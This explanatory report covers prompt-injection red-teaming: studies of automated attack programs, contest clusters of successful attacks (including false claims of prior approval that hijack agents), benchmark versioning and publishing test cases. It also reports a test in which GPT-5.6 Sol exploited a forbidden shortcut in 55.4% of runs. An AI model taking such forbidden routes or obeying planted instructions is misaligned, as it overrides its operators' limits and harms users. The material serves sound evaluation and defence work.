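In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer gains more from an attacking program that finds more successful attacks. They used two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which attacked two small models on 560 tasks. The researchers retrained the models on the successful attacks, either by rewarding good outcomes (reinforcement learning) or by having the model copy recorded good behaviour (supervised fine-tuning). They then tried three other kinds of attack on 40 new tasks.

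The table gives the highest ASR among the three.

| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | ASR after training | Attacks from PISmith | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 27.5% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 4,282 | 15.0% | 7,132 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 25.0% | 1,783 | 27.5% |
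| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,671 | 15.0% | 1,783 | 20.0% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but the difference is large only in the first row, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other rows it is one or two tasks. Even the first difference could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 1 percentage point lower with PISmith's attacks to 41 points higher. The two Llama collections differ in size by only 7%, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

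The experiment compares attack collections from two different programs, so it doesn't show that adding attacks from the same program makes a defence worse. Training on the larger collection also left Qwen3-4B no worse off than no training at all. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended model on them.

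More direct evidence that the collections were repetitive comes from He and colleagues, who had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then reduced those descriptions to a list of basic strategies. Another model rated how fully that list explained a separate set of attacks, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a program keeps finding useful new strategies, the score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first two of nine intervals.

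Both programs already had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the program could score well on such a measure by making superficial changes while reusing the same strategy. A team that removes duplicates by comparing text may therefore keep hundreds of versions of one attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already noted that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

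He and colleagues' own program gets an extra reward for successful attacks that the existing list of strategies doesn't explain. Its collection of attacks scored about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama, although its reward is based on the same score, which gives it an advantage. After training on these attacks with an improved method, the three models tested failed on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even against attackers with about 250 attempts per task. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86% before training. Because the training method changed too, these results don't show how much the more varied attacks contributed.

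Human-designed attacks can also be repetitive. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes AgentBeats, a contest that the cloud company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty-two teams each built an attacker and a defender on the same open model. The organisers sorted 1,433 winning attacks from 21 private scenarios into ten clusters by how they persuade the agent. Four clusters contained 664 of the attacks (46%), which together succeeded in 14 of the 21 scenarios. Attacks in one of these clusters falsely claimed prior approval, and worked against both an expenses assistant and an agent that reorders industrial supplies.

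Each of the other six clusters was concentrated in a single scenario. Attacks from three clusters succeeded in one email-sorting scenario, so a thousand attacks from one cluster would have left the other two untested. A suite therefore needs to cover both the forms of persuasion and the product's own tasks.

Near-copies can still be useful. About 9% of the winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed. Lambda attributes the difference to a word or a detail of formatting, but rerunning the same text might also have changed the result. A team that removes near-copies should keep the versions that worked and rerun some pairs of successful and failed versions to separate the effect of wording from chance.

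*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) criticises most existing benchmarks for covering few connected services and replaying the same attack text across runs. Repeating an attack adds little variety, so a suite's description should give the number of distinct strategies and scenarios as well as the number of attacks.

### When the test changes but its name doesn't

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, OpenAI reported a success rate of 27.0% for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. A reader could easily conclude that the model had become less safe.

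| | Anthropic, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | First-quarter 2026 competition | First-quarter and April competitions | First- and second-quarter competitions |
| Scenarios | 28 | Not stated | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 | 1,804 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not stated | 4.8% |

The attacks changed between Anthropic's two versions. If OpenAI used the same 37 scenarios and attacks on Sol still succeeded 20.0% of the time on the original 28, they would have to succeed about 49% of the time on the nine new ones to average 27.0%. That is plausible if the new scenarios are harder, so the new attacks could account for the whole rise.

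Other differences could also have contributed. OpenAI may have tested a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol, since it updated the model in August but kept the July version in some products. Anthropic's figure comes from OpenAI's public service, which may have had safeguards. OpenAI says safeguards were on for Astra but doesn't say whether they were on for Sol. Readers can't tell from the published information how much of the 7-point rise came from each change.

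Claude Opus 5's rate also rose between Anthropic's two cards, which suggests that the newer attacks are harder. But Anthropic had begun to include the fallback to older models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks either.

### Keeping scores comparable

A version number for the suite would make such changes visible. It should change whenever the team alters the cases, the judge, the host, the attempt budget or the rule for which models to include. Both companies' cards give the dates of the competitions behind the attacks, but a reader who sees only the name "Gray Swan benchmark" will miss them. OpenAI's Astra card also has a dated change log. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI reported that it had updated some alignment tests and rerun Astra on the new versions.

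Developers also need to rerun the old model on the new version of the suite. On the September version, Opus 5 scored 4.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, a drop of almost four fifths. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would have suggested a drop of only half.

Reprinting an old score doesn't provide the same check as rerunning the test. Claude Sonnet 5's results with thinking on the earlier coding test and the graphical-interface test are the same in both cards, apart from rounding, which suggests Anthropic carried them over from July. Opus 5's ASR on that coding test rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The fallback, which produced 57% of the valid responses in Opus 5's September test, may explain the rise. Sonnet 5 had no fallback, so rerunning it would have tested that explanation. If its rate had also risen, that would have meant something else in the test had changed.

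When one test replaces another, it helps to report results from both for a time. Anthropic's September card reports results for both coding attackers, so readers can compare the same models' scores on each before Anthropic makes the stronger attacker its main coding test.

### Where new cases come from

Gray Swan regularly runs new competitions and updates its benchmark from the results. Each update favours models that the competition did not target, so Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. This is fairer but excludes some older models that readers might want to compare.

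A refresh can also add cases that are hard for the wrong reason. The AgentBeats organisers tried each candidate scenario with a strong attacker against a weak defender, then with a weak attacker against a strong defender. They kept only scenarios that separated skilled teams from unskilled ones, and rebuilt one because it had rewarded persistence more than skill.

Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its latest models directly, and earlier system cards reported the results. That programme wasn't ready when Opus 5 launched, so Anthropic promised to add the results later. Such a programme can supply attacks aimed at the current model, but not always in time for the release decision.

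Real incidents provide cases that test designers might not have imagined. After its models were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test around the kind of hacking problem that had led to it. In the test, a model works on a very hard task with a forbidden shortcut available. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. This isn't an injection test, because it contains no planted instruction, but a team can turn an injection incident into test cases in the same way. The new cases should include variants of the original attack.

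Incidents are too rare to supply a whole suite. Lambda recommends also collecting near-misses, attacks that failed but would have succeeded with a small change. For a deployed product, these could include attacks where the agent obeyed the planted text but the host blocked the action.

### How much should developers publish?

Public cases let outsiders repeat a test and find mistakes in it. Gray Swan's error with the thinking setting mislabelled results in several of Anthropic's system cards, which shows the risk of relying on tests that few people can inspect. Public cases also let researchers try a defence on attacks its developers did not choose. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved much weaker on more varied data and attacks.

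But anyone can train on public cases, and attackers can learn from them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that others can't use it. Results on public cases can also be misleading, as they were in AgentBeats. Its public stage had ten scenarios and about 94,000 contests between attackers and defenders. When the organisers moved to private scenarios, a team that had built an attacker specialised for different types of scenario fell by at least 13 places, while a team that had used a general approach rose by at least 13. A defence tuned to a public suite could also do worse on private cases.

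Private cases also lose their value if developers change the product after every failure. A team can slow this by showing developers only the overall result until the release decision. It can then move any case the developers have examined into the regression set and write a replacement. The team should also check whether its model provider may train on its requests, because every test run sends the attack text to the provider.

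Publishing only some of the material keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. A developer can publish the scoring rules, the number of scenarios and distinct strategies, the results for each channel and a few harmless sample cases, while an outside evaluator holds the current attacks. When the developer retires a case, it can give researchers controlled access to its full text and run records, so they can check the old scores without making working attacks public.
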